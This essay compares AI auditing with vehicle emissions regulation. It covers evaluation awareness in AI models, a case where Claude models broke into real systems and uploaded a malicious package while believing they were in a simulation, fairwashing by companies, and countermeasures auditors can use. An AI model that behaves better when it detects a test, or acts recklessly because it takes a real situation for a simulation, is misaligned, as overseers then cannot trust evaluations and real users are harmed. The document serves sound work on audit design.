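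*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* summarises a finding by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute that newer open-weight models mention being tested more often, and that this inflates their measured safety. This seems to contradict Knecht and colleagues. Part of the disagreement may come from treating a correlation as a cause. Models tend to mention tests when a request is blatantly harmful, and they would probably refuse those requests anyway. Abdelnabi and Salem suspected this in their own data, where QwQ carried out 16% of tasks when it mentioned a test and 39% when it did not. Knecht and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the remarks themselves. But if the remarks are only a by-product of recognising a test, changing them would have little effect on a model's behaviour even when recognition does affect it.

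Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests, and the models complied with 18% on average. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13%, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12%. These results don't fit the idea that models behave well only when someone is watching. Only 21 of the 140 comparisons between framings were statistically significant, but a few differences were large. For example, presenting the request as hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points.

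The same study compared how well models recognised tests, how much their behaviour changed and how easily researchers could control the effect. Only one of 15 correlations between its measures was significant. A high score on a benchmark like EvalDetectBench therefore shows that a model could behave differently in tests, but is weak evidence that the model does.

All these experiments simulate ordinary use, and none compares how a model behaves in a test with how it behaves with its actual users. Together they show that some models change their behaviour in some tests, but nobody can yet predict by how much or in which direction.

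### System cards and an assessment that an evaluator declined to make

Developers publish test results in system cards, documents released with a model. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being evaluated in 10 to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3% for earlier models. Given the UK institute's results for Opus 4.6, such figures are best read as minimums.

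OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. Six days later it added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider the findings on evaluation awareness alongside the results. Apollo also tested the model and found higher rates of evaluation awareness. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo said the low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

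In November, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most of the company's alignment tests. The new model's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), also reported more signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, similar scores could hide worse behaviour in use.

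In 2026, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model. The model had mentioned being evaluated so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable, according to Heidari and colleagues, who cite a system card from Anthropic.

Declining to give a result avoids false reassurance, but it leaves regulators and buyers without one. Apollo gave them more to work with on GPT-6 Astra by publishing the figures and stating how little they prove. Auditors can also compare models. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that in July 2026 the company found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims) than its baseline models. But a comparison is reliable only if recognising a test affects all the models about equally, and the experiments on open models suggest that it often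 doesn't.

### Mistaking real use for a test

When Volkswagen's software misclassified ordinary driving as a test, the car's emissions stayed low. An AI model that misclassifies real use as a test may behave worse, because it may treat real consequences as imaginary.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes how its Claude models broke into real outside systems on four occasions during security tests. Their instructions said that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. Because the instructions were false, the testers were partly responsible for the models' initial mistake.

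In a milder case reported by Abdelnabi and Salem, an unedited Qwen3 wrote a fake product endorsement from the actor Dwayne Johnson after reasoning that the text was a hypothetical example.

Such mistakes could be common even in a model that is good at recognising tests, because tests make up so little of what a widely used model does. The model from the start of this section recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of ordinary requests for tests. If one request in 1,000 is a test, out of a million requests it will identify 800 tests and wrongly flag 199,800 ordinary requests. A model that becomes careless when it suspects a simulation would therefore be careless mostly with real users. An auditor who checks only whether a model behaves better in tests would miss this.

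### What a good score on a value audit can show

A model may score well on a value audit because it has good values, because it recognised the test, or both. Training can also produce a good score when neither is true. Kaplan recounts an experiment in which researchers gave a misaligned model further safety training on chat-style prompts. The model then looked well behaved in chat tests but still misbehaved when it carried out tasks as an agent. Its training had covered questions like those in the chat tests, so it didn't have to recognise a test to pass them.

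An auditor can look for an effect of test recognition by repeating the audit with a statement that it is a test, as *Value Leakage* did. If the score improves a lot, the values that the model shows depend on what the prompt says about its purpose, and the auditor should not treat the better score as a description of ordinary use. If the score doesn't change, recognition may make no difference to this model, or the model may have recognised the test the first time.

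Another check is to compare the most test-like questions with the least test-like. Kaplan did this after retraining models on harmful advice and found that answers to the most test-like questions had deteriorated at least as much as the others. This is mildly reassuring, but Kaplan couldn't rule out an effect, and even the least test-like questions may still be recognisable. Li and colleagues recommend that evaluators report how recognisable a benchmark is alongside its results, which would at least help regulators judge how cautiously to read them.

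Recognition probably threatens some audits more than others. A political questionnaire is likely to be easier to recognise than a résumé with an employer's instructions, which looks much like what a hiring system receives in use. However, format alone doesn't determine whether a model recognises a test. Donnelly and colleagues' model used its section sign in nearly all its answers to exam questions but in only 19% of its answers to multiple-choice questions about safety. Auditors therefore have to measure how recognisable their actual questions are, and can make them less so by building them from production traffic (real user requests). Subtracting a standard amount from every score to correct for recognition wouldn't work, because some models' scores would need to be raised.

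## Checking that the audited system is the one the public uses

A company can also pass an audit by giving the auditor a better product than its customers get. This works even if the model doesn't recognise the test, because the company makes the switch itself. Car regulators faced this problem more than fifty years ago.

### Ford's prototypes

In May 1972 Ford withdrew its applications to certify four engine families for its 1973 cars. Managers had discovered that test staff had done unauthorised maintenance on the prototypes without telling the EPA. Congress's auditor, the GAO, reported that the maintenance invalidated the results for those four families and for eight others whose tests were almost finished.

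Carmakers had to drive some prototypes for 50,000 miles to show how fast their emissions controls wore out. They could service these cars only on a fixed schedule unless the EPA approved more. Extra servicing made the test unrepresentative, because customers' cars wouldn't get it.

EPA officials told the GAO that they had no practical way to detect such maintenance by inspecting a car. But Ford's staff had recorded the work in the vehicles' logs and the company's computer system, so an inspector who visited the plant could have found the records. The EPA had ten people certifying cars and vans, none with the job of monitoring the makers' test sites, and it generally took the companies' data at face value. A court later fined Ford $3.5 million on 350 criminal counts, and the company settled other counts for the same amount, according to TIME's *Environment*.

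### Checks on production cars

Even an honestly tested prototype can be a poor guide to the cars customers buy. *A Historical Review of the U.S. Vehicle Emission Compliance Program* (He and Jin, 2017) describes the typical prototype as a high-quality handmade vehicle that can differ a lot from mass-produced cars.

The EPA therefore required makers to test cars as they left the assembly line. It also introduced Selective Enforcement Audits, in which its engineers arrived at a factory without notice and had the maker test a sample of new cars. A maker that failed had to stop production within 10 days, fix the fault, pass another audit and recall the affected cars. To avoid this, makers voluntarily began testing thousands of new cars a year. By 2000 cars rarely failed, and the EPA later reserved these audits for cases of possible fraud.

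The audits seem to have worked, but only for new cars. The EPA recalled over 30% of the cars made in the first 10 to 15 years of its programme, many of them because parts had worn out or failed.

In Europe, a carmaker supplies about a dozen or more pre-production cars for approval tests, according to the European Commission. The EU rules in force at the time of the Volkswagen diesel scandal, published on EUR-Lex, already provided for checks on production and on cars in service. But EU countries did not have to test cars already in circulation until the reforms that followed the scandal, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU’s response to the “dieselgate” scandal* (2019). National authorities are also legally required to attend some of the makers' own CO2 tests, but they don't always do so. In 2020 and 2021, Germany's attended 79, Italy's two and the Netherlands' none, the European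 Business Review reported.

For its 2021 programme, Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) got vehicles from hire fleets and bus operators so that manufacturers could not specially prepare or modify them (DVSA, *Vehicle Market Surveillance Unit*). Someone auditing an AI system can do something similar by opening an ordinary customer account.

### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

In April 2025 Meta entered a model labelled "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. It briefly ranked second. As Ferrara recounts, the Llama 4 Maverick that Meta released to the public was a different model. LMArena said Meta had not interpreted the leaderboard's policy as expected. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and revised its rules.

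Ferrara counts this as a defeat device triggered by where a request came from, since LMArena's requests went to the experimental version. That is debatable, because the word "Experimental" in the label partly disclosed the switch. But anyone who chose the released model because of the ranking relied on another model's score.

LMArena could have prevented the confusion by checking that the entry and the released model were the same file. This check should be easier for AI than it was for cars, because two copies of a file can be identical, while two cars always differ slightly.

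### How an AI product changes after an audit

The harder part is that people use a service built around the model, and the company can change the service without touching the model.

The service includes a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company or its customer puts before each user's message. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment, adding a real employer's details to the prompt greatly widened one model's racial gap. Filters are separate programs that block or replace some requests and answers. An auditor who tests a model without its filter may see answers that no user would get, and a company that loosens the filter after the audit changes what its users see.

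Routing sends different requests to different models, often to save money. Suppose the audited model has a gap of 1 percentage point in interview rates between two groups and handles 90% of requests, while a cheaper model with a gap of 11 points handles the rest. If both gaps favour the same group, the gap for the whole service is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2 points, double the audited figure.

Companies also update the model itself, sometimes without changing its name. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm under study changed without notice.

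After any of these changes, the audit result no longer describes the system people use. The company may have good reasons for the change, and an update may well make the product fairer.

### Why one source of answers is not enough

Fairwashing means showing an auditor fair behaviour that users do not get. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor can't detect it under two conditions. The first is that the auditor sends questions through a single interface that the company runs, sees only the answers, and has nothing to compare them with. The second is that the company knows the questions and the pass mark.

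In the proof, the company sends its real answers if they would pass the audit. If they would fail, it looks for a set of answers that would pass and sends those instead. If no such set exists, every company would fail on those questions, so the audit can't identify a fair one. In all other cases, the auditor receives passing answers, which the company can make look just like those of a fair company.

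Suppose an auditor submits 100 men and 100 women to a hiring tool, and the pass mark is an impact ratio of 0.80. The tool selects 30 of the men and 12 of the women, a ratio of 0.40. If the company falsely reports that the tool selected 24 women, the ratio becomes 0.80 and the tool passes. Submitting 10,000 candidates would make the estimate more precise but would not correct for the false reporting.

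A company can hide a small disparity by falsifying very few answers. Godinot and colleagues show that the number it must change is at least the amount by which the gap exceeds the limit, multiplied by the size of the smaller group. With 200 people in each group and a gap 1 percentage point over the limit, the minimum is 0.01 × 200, or two answers out of 400.

The result doesn't apply to every audit, because it assumes that the company can recognise the auditor's questions and answer them however it likes, and that the auditor has no other evidence. Researchers have tried to give the auditor other evidence, or to keep the company from knowing which questions the audit uses.

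### Comparing two sources

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose checking the audit interface against a source that the company does not control, such as observations of the public service. The check has four main steps:

1. The auditor sends questions to the audit interface and records the answers.
2. The auditor collects independent observations of what the public service does.
3. The auditor maps each observation to the entry that an honest audit interface would show. This can involve guesswork. For example, the audit interface of a hiring tool may have a field for gender while the public form takes only a résumé, so the auditor has to guess gender from first names.
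4. The auditor counts the mismatches and compares the total with the number that mapping errors alone would produce.

Suppose the mapping is right 94% of the time and the auditor makes 200 checks. An honest company will produce about 12 mismatches (0.06 × 200). By chance, the number will exceed 18 less than 5% of the time, so the auditor can flag a company with more than 18.

Now suppose the company falsifies one answer in ten. A mismatch occurs when the auditor correctly maps a falsified answer (0.10 × 0.94) or wrongly maps an honest one (0.90 × 0.06). Together these cases make up 14.8% of the checks, or about 30 mismatches, and the auditor will catch the company about 99% of the time.

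The check is much weaker against small falsifications. If the company changes one answer in 50, the expected number of mismatches is between 15 and 16, and the auditor will catch the falsification only about one time in five. The two changed answers in 400 from the earlier example would be almost impossible to detect. A company far over the limit has to falsify many answers and will probably be caught, but one slightly over may not be.

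Another difficulty is that a chatbot can answer the same question differently on different occasions, even when the company is honest. If this lowers the accuracy of the mapping to 80%, an honest company will produce about 40 mismatches in 200 checks. The auditor will then have only about a 60% chance of catching a company that falsifies one answer in ten, so value audits will usually need more checks than audits of hiring decisions.

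The researchers had no access to a real audit interface, so they simulated one using US census records. A model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and its impact ratio for women was 0.24. To appear fair, the simulated company had to change about 32% of the negative predictions for women to positive ones. Using 127 cross-checks detected this manipulation 70% of the time. The formula gives a detection rate of nearly 100% when 32% of all answers are false. The simulated rate may have been lower because the company changed only predictions about women, so less than 32% of all answers were false.

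#### Who measures the mapping error

The auditor needs to learn how often the mapping goes wrong from a source other than the company. In the example, a company that falsified one answer in ten could claim that the mapping was right only 85.2% of the time. The auditor would then expect about 30 mismatches from an honest company and raise the alarm line to about 38. The company's 30 mismatches would look normal, even though falsification caused some of them. More checks would not help, because the expected number of mismatches would rise in proportion.

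Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore say auditors should estimate the error from outside sources, such as censuses, surveys or journalistic investigations. These sources have to fit the people in the audit. The researchers' rule for guessing gender from the last letter of a name was 94.2% accurate on French names but would need replacing elsewhere.

#### What a mismatch proves

The company must also be unable to recognise the auditor on the public service. In Portland in 2014, Uber could recognise officials and show them a false version of its app, so comparing the app with an audit interface would have meant comparing two false sources.

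A large number of mismatches does not prove that a company cheated, because companies also make mistakes. Godinot and colleagues note that data shared with researchers has sometimes contained errors serious enough to undermine published work. Researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections, and others found inconsistencies in Meta's advertising system. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues treat such cases as evidence that manipulation is a real threat. They argue that if the two sources should match exactly, any discrepancy signals intentional manipulation, but an error could also cause one. A failed check is a good reason to demand records and an explanation, but the auditor still has to find the cause, as California's regulators did with Volkswagen.

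### Using answers the auditor already knows

An auditor who can't observe the public service may still know what many of the answers should be. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who has a set of cases with known correct answers. Falsifying answers to make a system look fair usually makes them less accurate, so the auditor suspects manipulation if too many are wrong.

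The method assumes that an honest company will always be accurate enough to avoid suspicion. The auditor's dataset also has to stay private, because a company that knew its contents could choose answers that were both fair and accurate enough to avoid suspicion.

The method worked poorly in simulations with census data and photographs of celebrities. The company could often hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. Increasing the number of cases to 5,000 solved the problem only when the task was to judge whether a celebrity was smiling. Models are consistently good at this, so the auditor could set a strict limit on errors. On the harder tasks, even unmanipulated models made many mistakes, so the company could pass off false answers as ordinary errors.

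Prior knowledge is even less useful in a value audit. Whether a person has a job is a matter of fact, but people may not agree on which of two patients a chatbot should treat first. The method also fails if the correct answers already treat the groups equally, because the company can then make its answers look fair without moving them away from the correct ones.

### Hiding the questions that count

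Godinot and colleagues instead keep the company from learning which of its answers the auditor will use. The company and the auditor first agree on a large set of cases. The company answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, which commits the company to those answers without revealing them. The auditor then picks cases at random and fetches the answers by private information retrieval, which lets someone read a database entry without the owner learning which one. The auditor sees only the answers it fetches, which limits how much the company has to reveal about its model.

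Hiding the selection doesn't reveal whether an answer is false, so the auditor adds "canaries", which are cases whose real answers it already has from the public service or from human labellers. If the company falsifies its answer to a canary, the auditor can see the mismatch. If the company falsifies a share *s* of its answers and fails to recognise a canary with probability *q*, the chance of catching it with *k* canaries is 1 − (1 − *qs*)^*k*.

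The researchers simulated a company that tried to hide half of its gap between groups, using a set of cases twice as large as the auditor's sample. The table shows the chance of catching the company with 50 canaries for three tasks: predicting reoffending (COMPAS), predicting credit card default, and detecting hate speech (HateDay).

| Data and groups compared | Real gap | Smaller group's share | Ordinary audit | Hidden questions |
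|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 16.4 points | 34% | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 14.8 points | 19% | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card default, gender | 2.8 points | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| HateDay, language | 0.8 points | 8% | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Using a larger set of cases does not by itself raise these chances. If the company falsifies twice as many answers in a set twice as large, the share of false answers stays the same, and so does the chance that they include a canary. The chances rise because the company does not know which cases the auditor will draw. The simulated company wanted an 80% chance of passing, so it had to leave a safety margin. Throughout the table, this meant closing the whole gap instead of half of it, which roughly doubled the share of false answers. A company willing to accept a higher risk of failing could falsify less and would be harder to catch.

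The cryptography takes little time. Fetching an answer from a database of about a gigabyte took roughly 0.12 seconds, although the company also has to produce answers for the whole set. The canaries may take more work, because someone has to establish each real answer independently. With only five canaries, the 90% in the first row falls to 21%.

The protocol also doesn't establish which system produced the answers. A company could run every case through a fairer model than the one its users get, and only the canaries could reveal the difference.

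The two-source check is probably better for most bias audits because it needs no special cryptography and directly compares the audited system with the public one. Hidden questions would be more useful when an auditor can verify only a few of the public system's real answers.

### Tying a certificate to a version

A regulator can also try to check that the public service runs on the system the auditor tested. The simplest tool is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, the code changes. The certificate could list hashes for the model and for the system prompt, filters, routing rules and settings, such as whether the model reasons before it answers. This list would serve roughly the same purpose as the recorded specification in type approval. An inspector could recompute the hashes later, but a match would show only that the company still had the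 audited files, not that the public service was using them.

Two technologies could help close that gap. Secure hardware can provide evidence of which program it is running, provided that the regulator trusts the hardware's maker. Zero-knowledge proofs let a company prove a claim about a model mathematically without revealing the model. For example, Godinot and colleagues cite a system by Franzese and colleagues (2025) that certifies a model's fairness on the data it receives in use. Godinot and colleagues warn that such cryptographic methods need the company's active cooperation and may take a lot of computing power.

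A cheaper arrangement would rely on records and spot checks. The company would log which version and settings produced each answer and keep the audited version available for retesting. Inspectors would use the service as ordinary customers, then ask for the logs of their own requests and rerun those requests on the audited version. A dishonest company could falsify its logs, but it would have to keep them consistent with the answers inspectors already had.

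### When to audit again

A company can change its model as soon as an audit ends, as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues concede in their 2025 paper. One safeguard is to make audit results expire. According to the GAO's report, American certificates for new cars lasted at most a year, and New York's rules require a bias audit of hiring tools every year. But a year is a long time for AI products. OpenAI, for example, introduced a successor to GPT-6 Astra within three months.

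A certificate should therefore lapse when the company replaces the model or offers it for a different use. But requiring a full audit after every edit to a system prompt, filter or routing rule would be too expensive. The length of an edit is a poor guide to its importance, as the hiring experiment showed.

Auditors could instead run a short set of questions through the public service after each of these edits, and at unpredictable times in between. If the result changed by more than the test's margin of error, the company would need a new audit. Because of that margin, even Kaplan's calibrated instrument could miss a change of several percentage points. The auditor would also have to keep the questions private and replace them regularly, or the company could tune its product to them.

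Other triggers don't depend on the company reporting a change. They include a failed two-source check, a log that doesn't match an inspector's answers, and a run of similar complaints from users.

For hiring software, the regulator also has to decide who must report changes. The vendor supplies the model, but the employer may rewrite the default prompt. A vendor's audit that used the default prompt is then weak evidence of how the employer's system behaves. The employer should at least have to repeat the short test with its own prompt.

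When cars failed a Selective Enforcement Audit, the maker had to halt production and recall vehicles it had already sold. An AI company that runs its own service can usually restore the audited version for all users at once, so a regulator could reasonably require this until the new version passes.

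## Measuring car emissions on the road

The road tests that exposed Volkswagen were a research project, and no law required them. The EU has since made road testing part of type approval. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016) defines "real driving emissions" (RDE) as a vehicle's emissions "under its normal conditions of use", which comes close to a definition of ecological validity. The harder task was to define normal driving precisely enough that a carmaker couldn't dispute a failure.

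The RDE test supplements the laboratory test. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443* (2023) sets out the version known as Euro 6e.

### Portable measurement

A portable emissions measurement system (PEMS) is a set of instruments that travels with the car. Analysers measure the concentration of each pollutant in the exhaust, a meter on the tailpipe measures how much exhaust flows out, and a satellite receiver records position, altitude and speed. The system has its own power supply, because drawing electricity from the engine would change the emissions.

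The flow meter is essential because concentration alone doesn't give the mass emitted. A diesel's NOx emissions in grams per second are 0.001593 times the concentration in parts per million times the exhaust flow in kilograms per second. A concentration of 25 parts per million and a flow of 0.02 kilograms per second give 0.8 milligrams per second. A car at a steady 36 km/h takes 100 seconds to cover a kilometre, so at that rate it emits 80 milligrams per kilometre (mg/km), the Euro 6 limit for diesel cars.

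Before an approval drive, testers run the car on rollers and compare the portable system with the laboratory's instruments. The two NOx readings must agree to within 10 mg/km or 12.5%, whichever is larger.

### Which trips count

The approval authority proposes a route on public roads. The car must have covered at least 3,000 kilometres. Testers drive it, park it for 6 to 72 hours and then start the test with a cold engine. They use the air conditioning as an owner would. They can choose any ordinary driving mode and load the car to 90% of its spare carrying capacity. The trip starts with urban driving, then moves to rural roads and motorways.

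| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Duration | 90 to 120 minutes |
| Urban driving (up to 60 km/h) | About 34% of the distance and never below 29%; average speed 15 to 40 km/h; stationary for 6 to 30% of the time |
| Rural driving (60 to 90 km/h) | About 33% of the distance |
| Motorway driving (over 90 km/h) | About 33% of the distance; at least 5 minutes above 100 km/h; normally no faster than 145 km/h |
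| Temperature | 0 to 35°C, or −7 to 38°C in the "extended" range |
| Altitude | Up to 700 metres, or 1,300 metres in the extended range |
| Hills | Less than 1,200 metres of climbing per 100 km; start and finish within 100 metres of the same height |

Each share of the distance may vary by 10 percentage points, but the car must cover at least 16 kilometres in each speed range. The ranges depend on speed, not place, so driving slowly in a motorway jam counts as urban driving. The temperature ranges are slightly narrower for the first cars approved under Euro 6e and end at 30°C and 35°C.

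After the drive, software checks whether the trip was valid:

1. *Conditions.* The trip has to meet the requirements in the table.
2. *Driving style.* For each moment of acceleration, the software multiplies speed by acceleration. If the average urban speed is 30 km/h, no more than 5% of these values may exceed 18.5 watts per kilogram. A car reaches that value at 36 km/h if it is gaining nearly 7 km/h every second. A separate minimum rules out trips with too little acceleration.
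3. *Workload.* The software looks at overlapping stretches of the trip, each long enough for the car to emit half as much CO2 as in the whole WLTP laboratory test. For a car rated at 130 g/km, that is about 1.5 kilograms, or 11 to 12 kilometres of driving at the official rate. It compares each stretch with the CO2 that the laboratory results predict for that speed. For an ordinary petrol or diesel car, at least half the stretches at low, medium and high speed must fall between 25% below the prediction and 40% above it (45% at low speed).

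Testers may not merge two trips or remove inconvenient minutes from one. Some conditions matter only if the car fails. For instance, if the weather is outside even the extended range, a result over the limit is invalid, but a pass still stands. This is reasonable because the car met the limit in harsher conditions than the rules require.

### Scoring a trip

Testers correct the measured NOx in three steps before comparing it with the limit. First, they divide emissions from any period in extended conditions by 1.6. They then reduce the result if the trip was unusually demanding, judged by the car's CO2 per kilometre. They make no reduction if the CO2 is up to 1.3 times the laboratory figure, but at 1.5 times they cut the NOx result by a third. Finally, they divide by 1.10 to allow for error in the portable instruments. The car has to meet the limit over both the whole trip and the urban part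 alone.

Suppose a diesel car emits 100 mg/km on a mild day and its CO2 is 20% above the laboratory figure. Its final result is 100 ÷ 1.10, or 91 mg/km, so the car fails. If its CO2 had been 50% above the laboratory figure, the result would have been 61 mg/km and the car would have passed.

Together, the corrections could let a diesel emit 211 mg/km of NOx and still meet a limit of 80, if the whole trip were driven in extended conditions with CO2 at 1.5 times the laboratory figure. The CO2 correction also has the side effect of allowing more NOx from a car whose laboratory CO2 figure is unrealistically low. This shouldn't matter for most cars in ordinary driving, since the average gap between road and laboratory CO2 under the WLTP has been under 20%.

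### Published rules and an unpredictable trip

A carmaker can read all of these rules, but it can't know in advance what the car will do at each moment of a test. Hills vary from route to route, and traffic lights, weather and the driver's habits make each trip different even on the same route. The maker must therefore certify that its cars would meet the limits on every valid trip, and regulators can later check this on their own trips.

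This largely solves the fairness problem with secret tests, because makers know in advance what their cars have to withstand. But they can't prepare for one speed schedule, as they could with the NEDC, or pass by using software that detects that schedule. An AI auditor could similarly publish the kinds of request a test may include and draw new requests for each test.

Makers can partly anticipate the trip, particularly at approval, when they supply the first car and may know the roads around the test centre. The equipment and the order of driving are also distinctive, so a car might in principle be programmed to detect a road test. A more certain weakness is that a maker can tune its cars to the published test boundaries and do little about emissions outside them.

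Unpredictability also makes results harder to compare. If one car emits 50 mg/km on a cool morning and another emits 65 in heavy traffic, the second isn't necessarily dirtier. The road test works well for deciding whether a car passes but poorly for ranking cars, which is a good reason to keep the laboratory test as well.

### Not-to-exceed limits in the United States

American regulators limit heavy diesel engines' emissions on the road without requiring a set trip. These "not-to-exceed" limits came out of the 1998 settlements with engine makers, and the EPA later wrote them into its general rules. Whenever an engine runs for at least 30 seconds within a defined zone of higher speeds and loads, its average emissions over that stretch must stay below a ceiling, typically 1.5 times the laboratory standard.

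A not-to-exceed limit can catch bursts of pollution that the European average would hide. If a car emits 500 mg/km for 5 kilometres of motorway and 50 mg/km for the other 75 kilometres of a trip, its average is 78 mg/km, so it passes the European test even before any corrections. The limit would catch the motorway burst if it fell within the zone.

However, the EPA eventually found that less than a tenth of the data from typical lorry driving counted, because engines kept leaving the zone before 30 seconds were up or their exhaust was too cool to qualify. Slow city driving was largely excluded, even though NOx equipment often works badly at those low temperatures. The strictness of a limit that applies "at all times" therefore depends on which times are counted. In December 2022 the EPA adopted a replacement for engines from model year 2027, which averages emissions over five-minute windows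 and includes idling and light loads.

### The conformity factor

When the EU introduced the road test, it let cars emit more on the road than in the laboratory. The conformity factor is the multiple of the laboratory limit that the road test allows, as DieselNet's *EU court rejects “excessively high” RDE NOx limits* (2018) explains. For a diesel car with a laboratory limit of 80 mg/km, the successive factors allowed these amounts:

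| Stage | Conformity factor | NOx allowed on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Transitional limit | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| Second limit, as first adopted | 1.5 | 120 mg/km |
| Second limit, as revised in 2018 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| Euro 6e | 1.10 | 88 mg/km |

The Euro 6e rules no longer raise the limit itself. Dividing the result by 1.10 has the same effect.

The argument for a factor above 1 is that portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones. Vibration and changing temperatures affect them, and their readings can drift during a two-hour drive. Without an allowance, a car that really emits 78 mg/km could fail because an analyser read slightly high.

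But the allowance also lets cars that exceed the limit pass. With a factor of 1.43, a car that really emits 110 mg/km passes even if the instruments are perfect. Regulators could instead make carmakers bear the risk of measurement error by designing their cars to emit somewhat less than the limit. Carmakers already have to do this to some extent, because their cars must pass on any valid trip.

The first factor set the road limit 110% above the laboratory limit. The Commission attributed only 50 percentage points of this to measurement error, and the rest gave makers time to redesign their cars. Even the 50 points proved too large an allowance for error, and the allowance for NOx fell to 10% after the Commission's research centre reviewed the performance of portable instruments in 2020 and 2021. The allowance for the number of particles is still 34% because particles are harder to count on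 the road.

### Paris, Brussels and Madrid go to court

Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which had restricted traffic to reduce pollution, challenged the first two factors. They argued that the Commission had no right to adopt NOx limits weaker than those in the Euro 6 law, which the European Parliament and member governments had passed.

The cities won in December 2018. According to the General Court of the European Union's *Press Release No 198/18* (2018), the emission limits were an essential part of the law, so the Commission could decide how to test cars but could not relax the limits by applying conformity factors. The court added that even if technical constraints could justify some adjustment, a difference this large made it impossible to know whether a car met the Euro 6 standard. It annulled only the relaxed road limits, but kept them in force for a year after any unsuccessful appeal.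 It rejected Paris's claim for €1 in damages for harm to its image.

Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed, and in January 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union set the judgment aside. The court's *Press Release No 2/22* (2022) explains that a city can challenge an EU rule of this kind only if the rule directly affects the city's legal position. The lower court had thought this rule did, because EU law stops governments from restricting the "circulation on the road" of approved cars. The Court of Justice read that ban as protecting carmakers' access to the market, not as preventing cities from limiting traffic for environmental reasons, so the cities had no standing to sue.

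The ruling left open whether the Commission had been entitled to relax the limits. The annulment never took effect, and the review of the instruments brought the factor down to 1.10 instead. The cities lost, but the court confirmed that type approval doesn't stop them from keeping diesels out.

### What happened to diesel emissions

The road test coincided with a large fall in NOx from new diesels. In 2017 the ICCT compared tests that several governments had run after the Volkswagen scandal, and found that Euro 6 diesels emitted on average more than four times the NOx limit on the road. In 2019 the German motoring club ADAC reported that the first diesels approved under the binding road limits emitted about three-quarters less NOx in its tests than earlier Euro 6 diesels, which had the same laboratory limit of 80 mg/km.

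Roadside measurements of passing traffic in European cities also show that the newer diesels emit much less NOx. This matters because neither carmakers nor drivers could prepare for those measurements.

The road test is probably the main reason newer cars emit less on the road, though comparing them with older cars can't prove it. Emissions equipment was improving, and after 2015 makers also had to worry about lawsuits, journalists and city bans. But the West Virginia team's BMW had mostly met a strict American limit on the road in 2013, so the technology already existed, and the road test gave every maker a reason to fit it and keep it working.

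### What the trip rules leave out

*On road vehicle emissions beyond RDE conditions* (2019) acknowledges that the RDE test covers a large share of real driving but excludes some altitudes, temperatures and driving styles. These exclusions affect some drivers much more than others. A winter morning in Finland can be colder than the test's minimum of −7°C, and a German motorist can legally drive faster than the test allows. A trip with 1,000 metres of climbing must be more than 83 kilometres long to qualify as a valid test. The West Virginia team's BMW emitted about ten times its limit on a road that climbed about 1,000 metres.

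The test also omits short trips. A diesel car emits extra NOx until its exhaust equipment warms up, and the test includes this period but averages it over a long drive. If warming up adds 500 milligrams, that is 31 mg/km over the test's minimum 16 urban kilometres, but 125 mg/km over a 4-kilometre drive to the shops, which is more than the whole limit.

The test also leaves out things people attach to cars, such as roof boxes. It sets no limit for carbon monoxide, although testers measure it. The 2019 study tested 21 cars, including ten diesels, in conditions outside the test's boundaries. In a related journal article on 19 cars, Suarez-Bertoa and colleagues reported that harder driving raised carbon monoxide emissions by up to 7.5 times.

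Widening the boundaries would bring more of this driving into the test, but carmakers would have to design every car for conditions that most owners rarely meet. Regulators have widened them a little, for example by raising the upper temperature limit. They could also publish results for extreme conditions without using those results to decide whether a car passes.

### In-service checks

Approval tests use nearly new cars, so the EU also requires tests of cars that people have been driving. Carmakers must start a new check on each family of similar cars at least every two years. Approval authorities must check at least 5% of each large carmaker's families every year, or two families if that is more, using both laboratory and road tests. They pick families they consider at high risk of failing and may add others at random. Other bodies can also run checks.

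Testers look for cars that owners have maintained properly. They ask about repairs, fuel and accidents without telling the owner what the answers imply, and reject cars with signs of tampering or misuse. They then test three to ten cars from the family, stopping as soon as the results are clear. The family fails if one car emits at least 2.5 times the limit, or if two cars emit at least 1.3 times the limit.

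A failure leads to an investigation of up to 60 working days. If the authority finds that the family doesn't comply, the maker must propose a remedy, and each government must ensure that at least 90% of the affected cars in its country get it within two years.

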